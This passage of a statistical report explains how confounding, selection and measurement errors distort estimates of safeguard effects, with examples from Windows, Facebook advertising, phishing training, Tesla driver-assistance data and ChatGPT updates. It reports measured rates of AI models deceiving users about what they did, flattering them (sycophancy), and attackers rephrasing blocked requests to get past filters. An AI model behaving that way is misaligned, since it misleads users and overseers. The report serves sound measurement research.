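Adjustment also halved the trial's own figure, from 0.43 to 0.21. It should make little difference in a large randomised trial. But 49.5% of the devices given the feature were highly engaged, against 44.9% of the rest. With about 11,500 devices in the smaller group, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than one point. Young and Dillon consider the groups balanced by a common rule of thumb, but that rule compares such gaps with the variation between devices, not with what chance would produce. Perhaps the feature was more likely to reach devices in heavy use. The two datasets agree after the same adjustment, but this is weaker evidence than a match with an unadjusted trial result would be.

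Adjustment did not help for the targeted outcome. The best estimate from the opt-in data was a fall of 54 points, compared with 43 points in the trial. Young and Dillon suspect an unrecorded confounder. The recorded characteristics barely predicted this outcome among adopters, with a score of 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A hidden confounder would have to be strong to explain the gap by itself. The targeted outcome occurred on 98.6% of devices without the feature and 45.4% of adopters' devices. If the feature had lowered the adopters' rate by 43 points, about 88% of their devices would have had the outcome without it and about 12% would not. That 12% is about eight times the 1.4% of other devices that did not have the outcome.

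The feature may also have had a larger effect on the people who chose it. Many had probably used it for longer than the trial's two weeks, and they may have wanted it because it suited the way they worked. The trial included only devices whose owners had not opted in, so it could not measure the effect on those who had. The 54-point estimate could be close to right for adopters and still too high for everyone else. Under either explanation, it would mislead a company planning to switch the feature on for all its users.

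The opt-in data did better at showing where the effect was larger. In the trial, the targeted outcome fell by 46 points in the most affected group of devices and by 23 points in the least affected. The opt-in data ranked the groups in the same order but showed falls of 56 and 41 points.

### Why some machine learning did no better than raw averages

Young and Dillon used machine learning to predict adoption and outcomes, because it can find complicated patterns without an analyst specifying them. These models have settings, such as the depth of a decision tree, that control how closely they fit the data. Tuning means trying different settings and keeping those that predict best on data that was not used to fit the model.

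A lightly tuned neural network predicted adoption no better than guessing and explained 3% to 4% of the variation in the general outcome, compared with 13% for the best model. Models this weak give nearly every device the same propensity score and predicted outcome. The doubly robust formula then returns roughly the raw difference, as it did for the chatbot when the log did not record caution.

A random forest, which averages many decision trees, failed differently at its default settings. It estimated an effect of −55 on the general outcome, with a standard error of 84, compared with 0.21 in the trial. Some of its propensity scores were so extreme that a few devices dominated the result. For example, an adopter with a score of 0.001 counts as 1,000 devices.

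Unlike the untuned models that failed, one based on gradient-boosted trees did nearly as well at its default settings as after tuning. These trees are built in sequence to correct earlier errors. Young and Dillon attribute the result to coincidence. An analyst can detect poor prediction without a trial by testing the models on held-out data, but this test cannot establish that the data include every confounder.

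### A biased estimate that passed its sensitivity test

Nobody can test directly for a confounder that is missing from the data. A sensitivity analysis instead calculates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. The version Young and Dillon used sets a limit on the bias:

bias ≤ |ρ| × C_Y × C_D × S.

C_Y reflects how much of the unexplained variation in the outcome the hidden factor accounts for, and C_D reflects how much the factor would improve the prediction of who adopts. The term ρ is the correlation between the factor's effects on the outcome and on adoption, and S converts the result to the outcome's units.

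Researchers often summarise this as a robustness value, the share of the remaining variation in both adoption and outcome that a hidden factor would have to explain to bring the estimate to zero. With ρ set at 0.5, the robustness value was 1.3% for the general outcome, where the estimate agreed with the trial, and about 75% for the targeted outcome, where the estimate was 11 points off. The less accurate estimate therefore looked much more secure against hidden factors.

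This happened because the test measures how far the estimate is from zero. Only an extremely strong confounder could produce a 54-point fall if the true effect were zero, but a much weaker one could turn a 43-point fall into a 54-point one. The effect on the general outcome was only about 0.03 standard deviations, so even a weak hidden confounder could have produced it.

Analysts usually judge whether such a confounder is plausible by comparing it with the strongest one they recorded. For the general outcome, the strongest recorded confounder was total device use, and a hidden factor of the same strength would have moved the targeted estimate by only about one point. This is reassuring only if the missing factor resembles the recorded ones, and an unrecorded motive may not resemble them.

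Young and Dillon recommend testing against values other than zero, such as the smallest effect that would justify the feature's drawbacks. Suppose a filter slows every reply and is worth having only if it cuts incidents by at least 20%. An estimated cut of 30% could easily pass the test against zero and fail the one against 20%.

### Facebook advertisements

Facebook offers a harder test because its own software largely decides who sees an advertisement. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) analysed 663 experiments in which a random group of users could see an advertiser's campaign and a control group could not. Typically, 23% of the users who could see the campaign never did, because they did not visit Facebook at the right time or other advertisers won the automated auctions for space on their screens.

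The researchers excluded the control group and compared people who saw the advertisement with people who did not, as an advertiser without a trial would have to. They adjusted for more than 5,000 recorded features, including Facebook's predictions of how likely each person was to respond. They used propensity scores and double machine learning, a method closely related to doubly robust estimation.

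The table gives the median lift. Lift is the percentage increase in an action among people who saw the advertisement, compared with what they would have done without seeing it.

| Action | Trial | Double machine learning | Propensity scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

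The better method overstated the median lift about threefold for early and middle steps and almost fivefold for final ones. Adjusted estimates were usually closer to the trial result than raw comparisons were, but about three-quarters of the results from double machine learning still differed from the trial by more than chance would explain. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023) studied 15 Facebook experiments and found that in half of them, every method's estimate of the increase in purchases was off by a factor of three.

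These gaps are much larger than the average gap in medicine. People who spend more time online see more advertisements and also buy more online, and Facebook's software targets people who are likely to respond. The effects of advertisements are also small. When an advertisement raises purchases by only 5%, a modest difference between the people who see it and those who don't can easily exceed the effect.

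Gordon and colleagues consider this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Whether a user saw an advertisement depended on details of each auction, such as competing bids and the latest prediction about that user. Advertising platforms typically do not keep all of these details. Storing them would be expensive, and a company that can run trials has little reason to do it. The estimates had smaller errors for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser.

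### Training staff to spot phishing emails

Phishing emails try to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send staff simulated ones and train those who click. KnowBe4 (2026), a company that sells such training, reports from data on 64,000 organisations that 33.2% of employees are likely to fall for a simulated attack before training, 20.1% after 90 days and 4.2% after a year. On its report page, KnowBe4 calls the fall over the full year an 87% reduction. In its press release it puts the reduction at 79%, which matches the fall from the 90-day figure.

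This before-and-after comparison has no untrained group. KnowBe4's *2022 Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* used the same three phases. Organisations that keep up a programme for a year may differ from those that stop, and the simulated emails may become easier to recognise.

A randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system, shows how much click rates in phishing tests depend on the choice of email. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of simulated attacks on 19,789 employees. Four randomly chosen groups saw a training page if they clicked on the link, while a fifth saw only an error page. About 31% of recipients clicked on a message about holiday policy, but fewer than 2% clicked on one about resetting an Outlook password. An employer that sent the first message before training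 and the second afterwards would see the click rate fall by 94% even if the training did nothing.

Every version of the emails went to both trained and untrained staff, so the trial could separate the effect of the training from the effect of the email. The trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average, and their odds of clicking were 9.5% lower (95% interval 5.0% to 13.7%). This is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes people who never saw the training because they never clicked. Many who did see it paid little attention, and over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds.

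The trial tested training pages shown after a click, while KnowBe4 describes a continuing programme, so the trial does not show that KnowBe4's figure is wrong by a factor of nine. All the hospital's staff had to take a separate annual course, so the trial measured what the pages added to it. That course used KnowBe4 material, and Ho and colleagues found no clear relationship between how recently people had completed it and how often they clicked. However, completion dates were not randomly assigned, and there was no group without the course.

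Within the trial, people who had completed an interactive training session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than others offered the same kind of training. Completion was not randomised, and people who finish a course may already be more careful, like the heart patients who took their placebo faithfully. Ho and colleagues think the training probably did help, because people who completed a simple information page did no better than those who left it unfinished. But an interactive session required people to answer every question, so those who finished one may have been more careful than those who finished a page of text.

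### What carries over to AI safeguards

The causes of these errors are likely to apply to AI deployment logs too. But the sizes of the errors do not transfer to AI safeguards, so a fivefold overstatement for advertisements is not an estimate of the error for a chatbot filter.

An optional filter is most like the Windows feature. Logs measure use well, so adjustment may remove much of the bias that comes from heavy users being more likely to opt in. It will remove less of the bias from the healthy-user effect, because caution and intent are harder to record. Chatbot logs also contain the text of people's requests, which the Windows data lacked and which may reveal some of their motives. An analyst should adjust only for requests made before the filter was turned on. People may change what they ask once the filter starts blocking requests, so adjusting for later ones could hide part of its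 effect.

Serious incidents are also rare, so the models have few examples to learn from. Gordon and colleagues used only experiments with at least a million users in the group that could see the advertisement, and only outcomes that occurred for at least 5,000 of those users. The invented chatbot service would record about 410 incidents a month. A company can use held-out data to check how well its log predicts incidents. If the predictions are little better than guessing, adjusting for the same variables is unlikely to remove much bias, as with the targeted outcome in Windows.

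Safeguards that a risk classifier turns on are closer to Facebook's advertisements, because software selects people for both by predicting the outcome. But the bias would usually be in the opposite direction, making the safeguards look worse than they are. An AI company could avoid part of Facebook's data problem by storing the classifier's score and the rule in force at each decision.

Attempts to get round a filter vary in difficulty, as phishing emails do, so the number that succeed could fall from one month to the next only because the attempts were weaker. Keeping the new filter off for a holdback group would show whether the attempts had weakened.

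AI systems also have a source of randomness that most medical records lack, because a language model usually draws each word at random from calculated probabilities. The same request could therefore have produced a different answer. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes logging an answer the system could have given alongside the one it gave, with their relative probabilities. Under the paper's assumptions, an analyst can then estimate the effect of a feature of the answers, such as a warning, even when hidden confounders influence both what users want and which answers they might receive. The method works only if the system chose at random with known probabilities, so it would not help with a filter that users switch on themselves.

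## How AI logs and incident records are produced, and the errors that follow

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a fake bank message to steal people's passwords. Months later, this conversation may be counted in a statistic, such as a 20% fall in harmful answers after a new filter was introduced. Before then, software chooses which model will answer, the filter blocks the request or lets it through, a classifier labels the result, and a victim may report it. Each step can bias the statistic, and most of these biases have an equivalent in medicine.

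### Which account asks, and which model answers

Logs usually track accounts rather than people. If a company bans a scammer's account and he opens another that afternoon, the log shows one fewer dangerous user, which makes bans look more effective than they are. Medical studies have a similar problem when patients drop out and researchers no longer know what happens to them.

Next, a router may choose the model under a policy the company set earlier. In the example from Frauen and colleagues, the router sends harder queries to a larger model. Invented figures for a million queries show how much this can distort a comparison.

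| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult queries received | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Ordinary queries received | 90,000 | 810,000 |
| Harmful answers per 1,000 difficult queries | 10 | 20 |
| Harmful answers per 1,000 ordinary queries | 0.5 | 1 |
| Harmful answers per 1,000 queries overall | 5.25 | 1.23 |

The larger model is half as likely as the smaller one to give a harmful answer to either kind of query, but its overall rate of harmful answers is more than four times as high. If the company relied on the overall rates and sent every query to the smaller model, harmful answers would rise from 1,955 to 2,900.

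This is confounding by indication, as when doctors give a drug to their sickest patients. But a doctor may decide partly on how a patient looks, which the medical record might not mention. A router can use only the data it receives, so a company that saves those data can compare queries that were equally likely to be sent to a given model. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and logged context are enough for this adjustment. For example, users who can pick a model themselves may have reasons that the log does not contain. Adjustment also requires that similar queries sometimes go to each model (overlap), which does not happen if the router sends every difficult query to the larger model.

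### What a block records

If a filter stops a request, the log contains a block and no answer. The number of blocks can exceed the number of harms prevented, because the model might have refused some of those requests anyway. If a filter blocks 1,000 requests and the model would have refused 800 of them, the filter prevented at most 200 harmful answers. Counting the tumours found by cancer screening has the same problem, because some of them would never have made anyone ill.

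A company may also have human reviewers read only the conversations that the filter flagged. It then learns how often the filter was wrong to flag something, but not how many harmful conversations the filter missed. In studies of medical tests, this is called verification bias. Doctors usually do a biopsy only on people who test positive, so missed cases are rarely found and the test seems to catch a larger share of disease than it does.

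### When the judge shares the filter's definitions

Paying people to read millions of conversations is expensive, so companies often use an automated judge, usually another language model, to label answers as harmful or not. They may base the judge and the filter on the same written policy, or even train them on the same examples.

Suppose a model would give 100 harmful answers without the filter. The policy describes 70 of them well, but the other 30 involve a new kind of scam that neither the filter nor the judge detects. The filter stops 63 of the 70. The judge therefore counts 70 harmful answers without the filter and 7 with it, a 90% reduction, while the true number falls from 100 to 37, a 63% reduction.

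Medical researchers call a related error incorporation bias, which arises when the test under study helps decide who counts as ill. Random assignment does not remove the error, because the judge would miss the new scams in both groups. A larger sample does not remove it either. Frauen and colleagues describe methods that use a small sample labelled by people to correct the judge's labels on a much larger one. To evaluate a safeguard this way, those people would need a definition of harm that did not come from the filter's policy, and their sample would have to include conversations the filter let through.

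### Rare harms and false positives

A judge that makes few mistakes can still be wrong about most of what it flags if harm is rare. Let p be the share of conversations that are harmful and s the share of those that the judge flags. Its false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake. Then

share flagged = s × p + f × (1 − p).

Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a month, 1,000 of them harmful, and the judge flags 90% of the harmful ones.

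| | Harmful conversations | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguard | 1,000 | 0.10% | 900 | 9,999 | 10,899 |
| Harm falls by 20% | 800 | 0.10% | 720 | 9,999 | 10,719 |
| Harm falls by 20%, more false positives | 800 | 0.12% | 720 | 11,999 | 12,719 |
| Harm does not change, fewer false positives | 1,000 | 0.08% | 900 | 7,999 | 8,899 |

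A real cut of 20% reduces flags by less than 2%. If the false-positive rate rises slightly at the same time, flags rise by 17% and the safeguard appears to have done harm. In the last row, the safeguard has no effect, but flags fall by 18%. Even a fall in the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.0982% would reduce flags as much as the real cut does.

Changes this small could easily happen even if nobody changes the judge. A new model may phrase its answers differently, or a news story about bank fraud may lead thousands of people to ask innocent questions about scams. The error can go in either direction. The same problem occurs in medicine, where rare diseases can seem to become more or less common when doctors change how they diagnose them.

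Running the same judge on two randomly assigned groups in the same month mostly solves this problem, because the false-positive rate should be about the same in both. The rates may differ if the safeguard changes the text the judge reads. For example, a crude judge might flag fraud warnings that the safeguard adds to answers. Human reviewers could check the flagged conversations instead, but only about one in 12 would be harmful.

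### What people do after a block

A scammer whose request is blocked may rephrase it or try another product. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a scam message, and all of them would get one without a filter. The filter blocks 900. Of those, 450 rephrase the request, and 300 of the 450 succeed. Another 200 get the message from a different company's chatbot.

| What the company counts | Without the filter | With the filter | Apparent cut |
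|---|---|---|---|
| First requests answered | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 90% |
| All requests answered | 1,000 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,450 | 72% |
| People who got the message here | 1,000 | 400 | 60% |
| People who got the message anywhere | 1,000 | 600 | 40% |

The company needs to link each person's requests to calculate the 60%, and it cannot get the 40% from its own log. Displacement makes a filter look more effective than it is, as it did with speed cameras when drivers took other roads. The same thing happens in medicine when a patient who is refused a prescription gets it from someone else.

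A two-week A/B test can overstate a new filter's lasting effect because attackers may not have looked for its weaknesses yet. Once someone finds a way past the filter, the method can spread online within hours. The overstatement could be larger if only 5% of accounts have the filter, since attackers then gain little by beating it.

Users with no bad intentions also adapt. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows how this can reverse the ranking of two models. In the paper's invented example, 100 users of each model ask for a routine email. Both models write a usable one 90% of the time, but the new model's emails are excellent 80% of the time and the old model's only 10%. Users who receive an excellent email ask for a difficult one next. Those who receive a merely usable one make another routine request, and the rest leave.

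The new model succeeds with 70% of difficult emails and the old one with 30%, and they do equally well on routine ones. Yet in the second round the new model succeeds with 65 of 90 requests and the old one with 75, because 80 of the new model's requests are now difficult, compared with 10 of the old model's. If the new model had received the old model's requests, it would have succeeded with 79. The gap therefore has two parts:

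difference between groups (−10) = difference on the same requests (+4) + effect of harder requests (−14).

An offline evaluation measures the +4, which Li calls the common-distribution effect, while an A/B test measures the −10, the induced-distribution effect. Both are unbiased, but they estimate different quantities. Li shows that they must favour the same model when the difference between the models on the same requests is large enough compared with the change in what users ask.

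In the same way, a safeguard that helps a chatbot respond better to distress might lead more people to confide in it. Even a perfectly randomised test could then show more incidents per user, because more conversations would be about distress. A company could also lower its incident rate by steering people towards easier topics, without making any answer safer. Medicine's nearest equivalent is risk compensation, where people who feel protected take more risks. Li's paper is theoretical, so it does not show how often any of this happens.

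### Incident records and missing denominators

A victim who receives the scam message may report it to the company, the police or a public database, or tell nobody. Incident records usually leave out the conversations that could have led to harm but did not, so they lack the denominator needed to calculate a rate of harm.

Carmakers in the United States have to report serious crashes if a Level 2 driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, was in use within 30 seconds before the crash. They don't have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel, according to *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the page where NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, publishes the reports. Tesla reported 207 such crashes in May 2026, its highest monthly total (Anderson, *Tesla Hits a New Record for Autopilot and FSD Crashes*). If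 Tesla's customers had used the systems for twice as many miles as a year earlier, the total could have doubled with no change in the risk per mile.

Better monitoring also raises the number of reported incidents. NHTSA warns that a carmaker whose vehicles send crash data automatically may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to tell it. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes how Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post. A company that looks hard for incidents can therefore seem more dangerous than one that doesn't. Automatic reporting may still miss some of the worst crashes because, as a letter from Senator Markey's office (2026) points out, a crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it.

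Publicity affects reporting too. For example, the number of incidents involving Cruise in a public database rose after its robotaxis had almost stopped crashing. Reports of a drug's side effects can also increase after news coverage. A safeguard may therefore seem to fail if it is released early in a scandal, when reports are still increasing, or seem to succeed if it is released at the peak, before the press loses interest.

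Even with a denominator, two rates are comparable only if they count the same events. Electrek calculated that Tesla's robotaxis had crashed about once every 55,000 miles, nine times as often as human drivers, who have one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. But people do not report every minor crash to the police. Adding an estimate of unreported crashes raises the human rate to about one every 200,000 miles and lowers the ratio to less than four, so the mismatched counts had made the AI system look worse than it was.

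Researchers can obtain these denominators. MITRE (2025) pooled mileage data from several carmakers, and its estimates of driver-assistance effects agreed with earlier studies. IIHS, a research institute funded by American car insurers, has asked NHTSA to require standard mileage reports.

### How adjustment changed driver-assistance crash rates

Tesla's early safety reports gave crash rates with and without Autopilot, its Level 2 system. From mid-2018 to early 2021, cars using Autopilot had 43% fewer crashes per mile than Teslas driven manually with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, adjusted the rates for road type. About 93% of Autopilot miles were on freeways, compared with 30% of manual miles, and drivers in a large American study had crashed twice as often per mile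 on other roads as on freeways. After the adjustment, the difference shrank to 10%, and Autopilot had the higher crash rate in two of the 11 quarters.

Goodall also adjusted for age, because Tesla owners are more often middle-aged than other drivers. This raised the crash rates by about 11%. The age adjustment matters when comparing Teslas with other cars, but it barely affects the comparison between Autopilot and manual driving, because he had to assume the same ages for both. The road adjustment relied on a study of only 28 cars, mostly around Boston, so the 10% figure is rough.

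*Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology* (Lennox, Scully and colleagues, 2024) applied Goodall's method to newer Tesla data and found a larger, statistically significant benefit. Autopilot's crash rate started about a fifth below the rate for manual highway driving, and the gap grew. But the data were retrieved in May 2023, four months after Tesla revised its past reports. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) compared the old and new versions. For the same 11 quarters, the new version gave an average of 71 crashes per 100 million miles without Autopilot, while the old version gave 49 for manual driving with active safety features.

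The new category was supposed to combine manual driving with and without those features. But in eight of the 11 quarters its rate was higher than both older rates, which is impossible for an average of the two unless the underlying data changed. Goodall suggests that some data may be missing. The higher manual rate probably explains much of the benefit that Lennox and colleagues found.

*Convenience or safety system* (Cicchino, 2024) used police crash reports to study ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system. It compared cars that had the system with cars that had only automatic emergency braking, adjusting for state, model year, and the driver's age and sex. On highways, where drivers mainly use the system, equipped cars had 26% fewer rear-end crashes per mile, with an interval from 45% fewer to no difference. On roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use it, equipped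 cars had 43% fewer.

ProPILOT is unlikely to have prevented crashes on roads where it was mostly off, so the cars or their drivers must have differed in other ways. This is like the comparison that found fewer deaths among vaccinated people before the influenza season. IIHS (2024) suggests that better headlights were one reason, because cars with ProPILOT more often had them and the difference in lane-departure crashes was greatest in the dark. However, Cicchino could not separate mileage by road type. If ProPILOT owners did more of their driving on highways, her figures would understate the benefit there and overstate it on slow roads. An early bulletin from HLDI, the sister organisation of IIHS, had concluded that ProPILOT was preventing crashes.

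Tesla has made larger claims for its newer Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Reuters (2026) examined Tesla's claim that cars using FSD or Autopilot went ten times as far between crashes as the average driver. Tesla had counted crashes of its own cars only if an airbag went off, but for other cars it had counted every crash that needed a tow truck. When a researcher counted only airbag crashes for both groups, the ratio fell to about three. The lower ratio still doesn't account for the age of the cars. The Teslas were 4.1 years old on average, compared with 12.8 years for the national fleet, and newer cars of every make have better safety equipment.

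Tesla argues that comparing FSD with manual driving in its own cars is the most valid approach, since the vehicles and crash sensors are the same. This removes the problems with vehicle age and crash definitions. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* makes that comparison using figures Tesla published in November 2025. Teslas using FSD drove 8.9 million miles per major collision, compared with 1.5 million for the average American car but 5 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features.

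For Europe, EVwire reports 12 collisions in 102 million km with FSD and 627 in 1,296 million km of manual driving, so the manual collision rate was 4.1 times the FSD rate. But 64% of the FSD distance was on highways, compared with 45% of the manual distance. With the same mix of roads, the ratio falls to about 3.1. Because there were only 12 FSD collisions, it could plausibly be less than two or more than five.

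The table converts these results into percentages.

| Comparison | Fewer crashes per mile, first figure | After adjustment | What the adjustment made equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot and manual Teslas, Goodall | 43% | 10% | Road type |
| FSD or Autopilot and the average driver, Reuters | 90% | 67% | Type of crash |
| FSD, American data, Koopman | 83% | 44% | Make of car and safety features |
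| FSD, European data, EVwire | 76% | 68% | Road type |

Every adjustment reduced the apparent benefit, but nobody has compared these figures with a randomised trial, so the size of the remaining bias is unknown. Drivers choose when to turn the system on and, according to Reuters, often avoid it in complicated traffic. A report in the AI Incident Database adds that manual driving in a car with Autopilot may include more curves, poor lane markings and bad weather. These differences would make the systems look safer than they are, even within one fleet and on one type of road.

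### Where logs are better than medical records

An AI company's own logs provide the denominator for a rate of harm, because they record every conversation, not only the harmful ones. They also record to the second when a safeguard was on, whereas insurance claims may show when a patient collected a drug but not whether she took it.

Logs can also keep the full text of conversations, so a company can measure an outcome again later, whereas a hospital cannot re-examine last year's patients as they were then. If the company's judge changed in June, it can run the new version on conversations from both May and July. This relabelling removes the effect of the change in the judge, but the false-positive rate may still differ between the two months if people wrote about different things.

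*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* points out that an analyst who has saved a request and its context can rerun the same version of the model, if it is still available, to see what else it might have answered. As in an offline evaluation, though, no user responds to the new answers, and Li's example suggests that the missing responses can matter a great deal.

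Random assignment also requires only a small share of queries. In the routing example, the company could send 1% of queries to a model chosen by a coin toss. Each model would get about 5,000 queries, and the company would expect around 7 harmful answers from the larger model and 15 from the smaller one, a gap that chance could easily produce. With 10% of queries, it would expect about 73 and 145, enough to show clearly that the larger model was safer.

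## Reported effects of AI safeguards beside controlled comparisons

Researchers have measured several AI safeguards in more than one way, as they did with the Windows feature. But the measurements usually differ in something besides randomisation, such as the prompts, the older model used for comparison or the outcome measured, and any of these differences can cause a gap between the results.

Some of these safeguards change how a chatbot responds. In other cases AI is itself the safeguard, checking the work of doctors.

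### One ChatGPT update, measured three ways

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how much less often responses in live traffic fell short of the company's guidelines after the update. Psychiatrists and psychologists also rated more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations, and an automated grader scored the models on over 1,000 difficult test conversations for each topic.

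The table shows the fall in undesired responses. OpenAI published the automated results as compliance scores, so the last column is calculated from them. For mental health, compliance rose from 27.3% to 92.6%, which means failures fell from 72.7% to 7.4%.

| | Live traffic | Clinicians' ratings | Automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model used for comparison | August version of GPT-5 | GPT-4o | August version of GPT-5 |
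| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 90% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 80% | 42% | 95% |

The live figures are 1.25 to 1.9 times as large as the clinicians' figures. This gap could arise without confounding, because the live figures compare the new model with the August GPT-5 and the clinicians' figures compare it with GPT-4o. Even on identical prompts, both mental health figures could be right if the August GPT-5 had given 1.74 times as many undesired responses as GPT-4o (0.61 ÷ 0.35). A newer model can do worse than an older one on some measures. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the fast version of GPT-5 did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and on sexually exploitative content.

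Disagreement between clinicians could also have made their estimates of the reduction in undesired responses too low. Any two of them agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. If each clinician misjudged 15% of responses at random, two of them would agree about 75% of the time. With that error rate, if undesired responses fell from 40% to 14%, a cut of 65%, the clinicians would report a fall from 43% to 25%, a cut of 42%.

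OpenAI does not describe a randomised comparison for any of the live figures, so they may reflect changes in who was using ChatGPT and what they asked, as well as any effect of the safeguards. The self-harm figure also combines the effects of the new model with those of other safeguards that OpenAI introduced over the same period. About 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change results for conversations this rare.

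All three methods measure whether responses met OpenAI's guidelines. None of them records whether users came to less harm.

### Prompts chosen because a model failed on them

The largest improvements in the table come from the automated tests of mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these tests around cases where its existing models were not yet responding well. The older model therefore scored low by design.

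A test built from one model's failures can show an improvement where there is none. In an invented example, two equally good models each fail on 1,000 of 10,000 prompts, and they share 400 of those failures. If an engineer tests both models on the old model's 1,000 failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one 60%. Testing them on the new model's failures would reverse the scores. This effect is closely related to regression to the mean, except that the engineer has selected extreme prompts instead of an extreme month.

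Selection probably explains only part of OpenAI's result. A new model that was no better overall than the old one would have to pass nearly all the prompts the old one had failed to score 93% on such a test. That is unlikely, because two versions of the same model probably share many weaknesses. But the result does not justify expecting failures to fall by 90% in ordinary use, and OpenAI says that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic.

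The measured reduction also varies between tests of the same topic. The 61% fall in self-harm failures in the table comes from a test of whether responses fully met the guidelines. On two other self-harm tests in the addendum, which look for content that OpenAI prohibits, failures fell by 47% and 44%.

### Offline and live results for GPT-5

OpenAI has published both offline and A/B test results on sycophancy. After withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update, it trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. On a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, the average sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the fast version of GPT-5. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users.

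OpenAI does not describe how it assigned users to the two models. If it did so at random, selection bias cannot explain the live figures, and the close agreement between the offline and live results suggests that the offline prompts were a reasonable guide to real use. The agreement is less informative than it looks, however, because one figure is an average score and the other counts responses. OpenAI also calls the live measurement preliminary and gives no intervals. It had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and if the same scoring method produced both results, neither would include any flattery that the method failed to detect.

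OpenAI also tested GPT-5 for deception, meaning responses that misrepresent what the model did or how it reasoned. This table compares the reasoning version of GPT-5 with o3, the model it replaced.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception on coding tasks, some of them impossible | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| Deception when web browsing tools are broken | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Deception about images that are missing | 87% | 9% | 90% |
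| Unanswerable questions that the model answers anyway | 56% | 47% | 16% |
| Responses flagged as deceptive in conversations typical of real use | 4.8% | 2.1% | 56% |

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on impossible coding tasks, broken tools and requests with missing content, so the top three tests closely resemble its training. The improvement was much smaller on the unanswerable questions, which come from a benchmark by outside researchers. In typical conversations, deception was already far less common, and it fell by 56%. That figure comes from an automated monitor, and about a fifth of the monitor's flags were wrong when OpenAI checked it on other data. If false alarms were equally common for both models, the real fall would be nearer 70%.

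Results for factual accuracy also depend on the prompts. On short factual questions without web access, GPT-5 made errors 13% less often than o3. On prompts typical of ChatGPT use, with web access, the share of its claims that were wrong was 65% smaller. On two public sets of questions that call for long, detailed answers, it made less than a fifth as many errors. These controlled comparisons of the same two models are all correct, but a company that published only one could give a very misleading impression of what users would notice.

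### An AI safety net in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi where clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, see most patients. Its software includes AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during the visit. A green signal means no concerns, a yellow one comes with advice, and a red one interrupts the officer with a warning. The officer must acknowledge a red alert but doesn't have to change the decision.

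In early 2025, Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits. Physicians who did not know which group a visit belonged to rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. Their ratings showed 16% fewer diagnostic errors with the tool (7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

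AI Consult also ran in shadow mode for clinicians without access, logging its alerts without showing them. In the first month, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda's reviewers considered the alerts good, but clinicians with access often ignored or missed them. Without the shadow log, Penda would not have known that the rate was about the same for clinicians who had never seen an alert.

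Penda made the software faster, then coached clinicians and told each one how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The tool cut treatment errors by an estimated 4% in the first month (with an interval from an 11% cut to a 3% rise) and 13% afterwards. An offline evaluation of the alerts' accuracy could not have predicted this change, because the change depended mostly on how clinicians responded to the alerts.

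Only clinicians with the tool received the coaching, so the 13% is the combined effect of the alerts and the campaign. A clinic that installed AI Consult and did nothing else might see an effect closer to the one in the first month.

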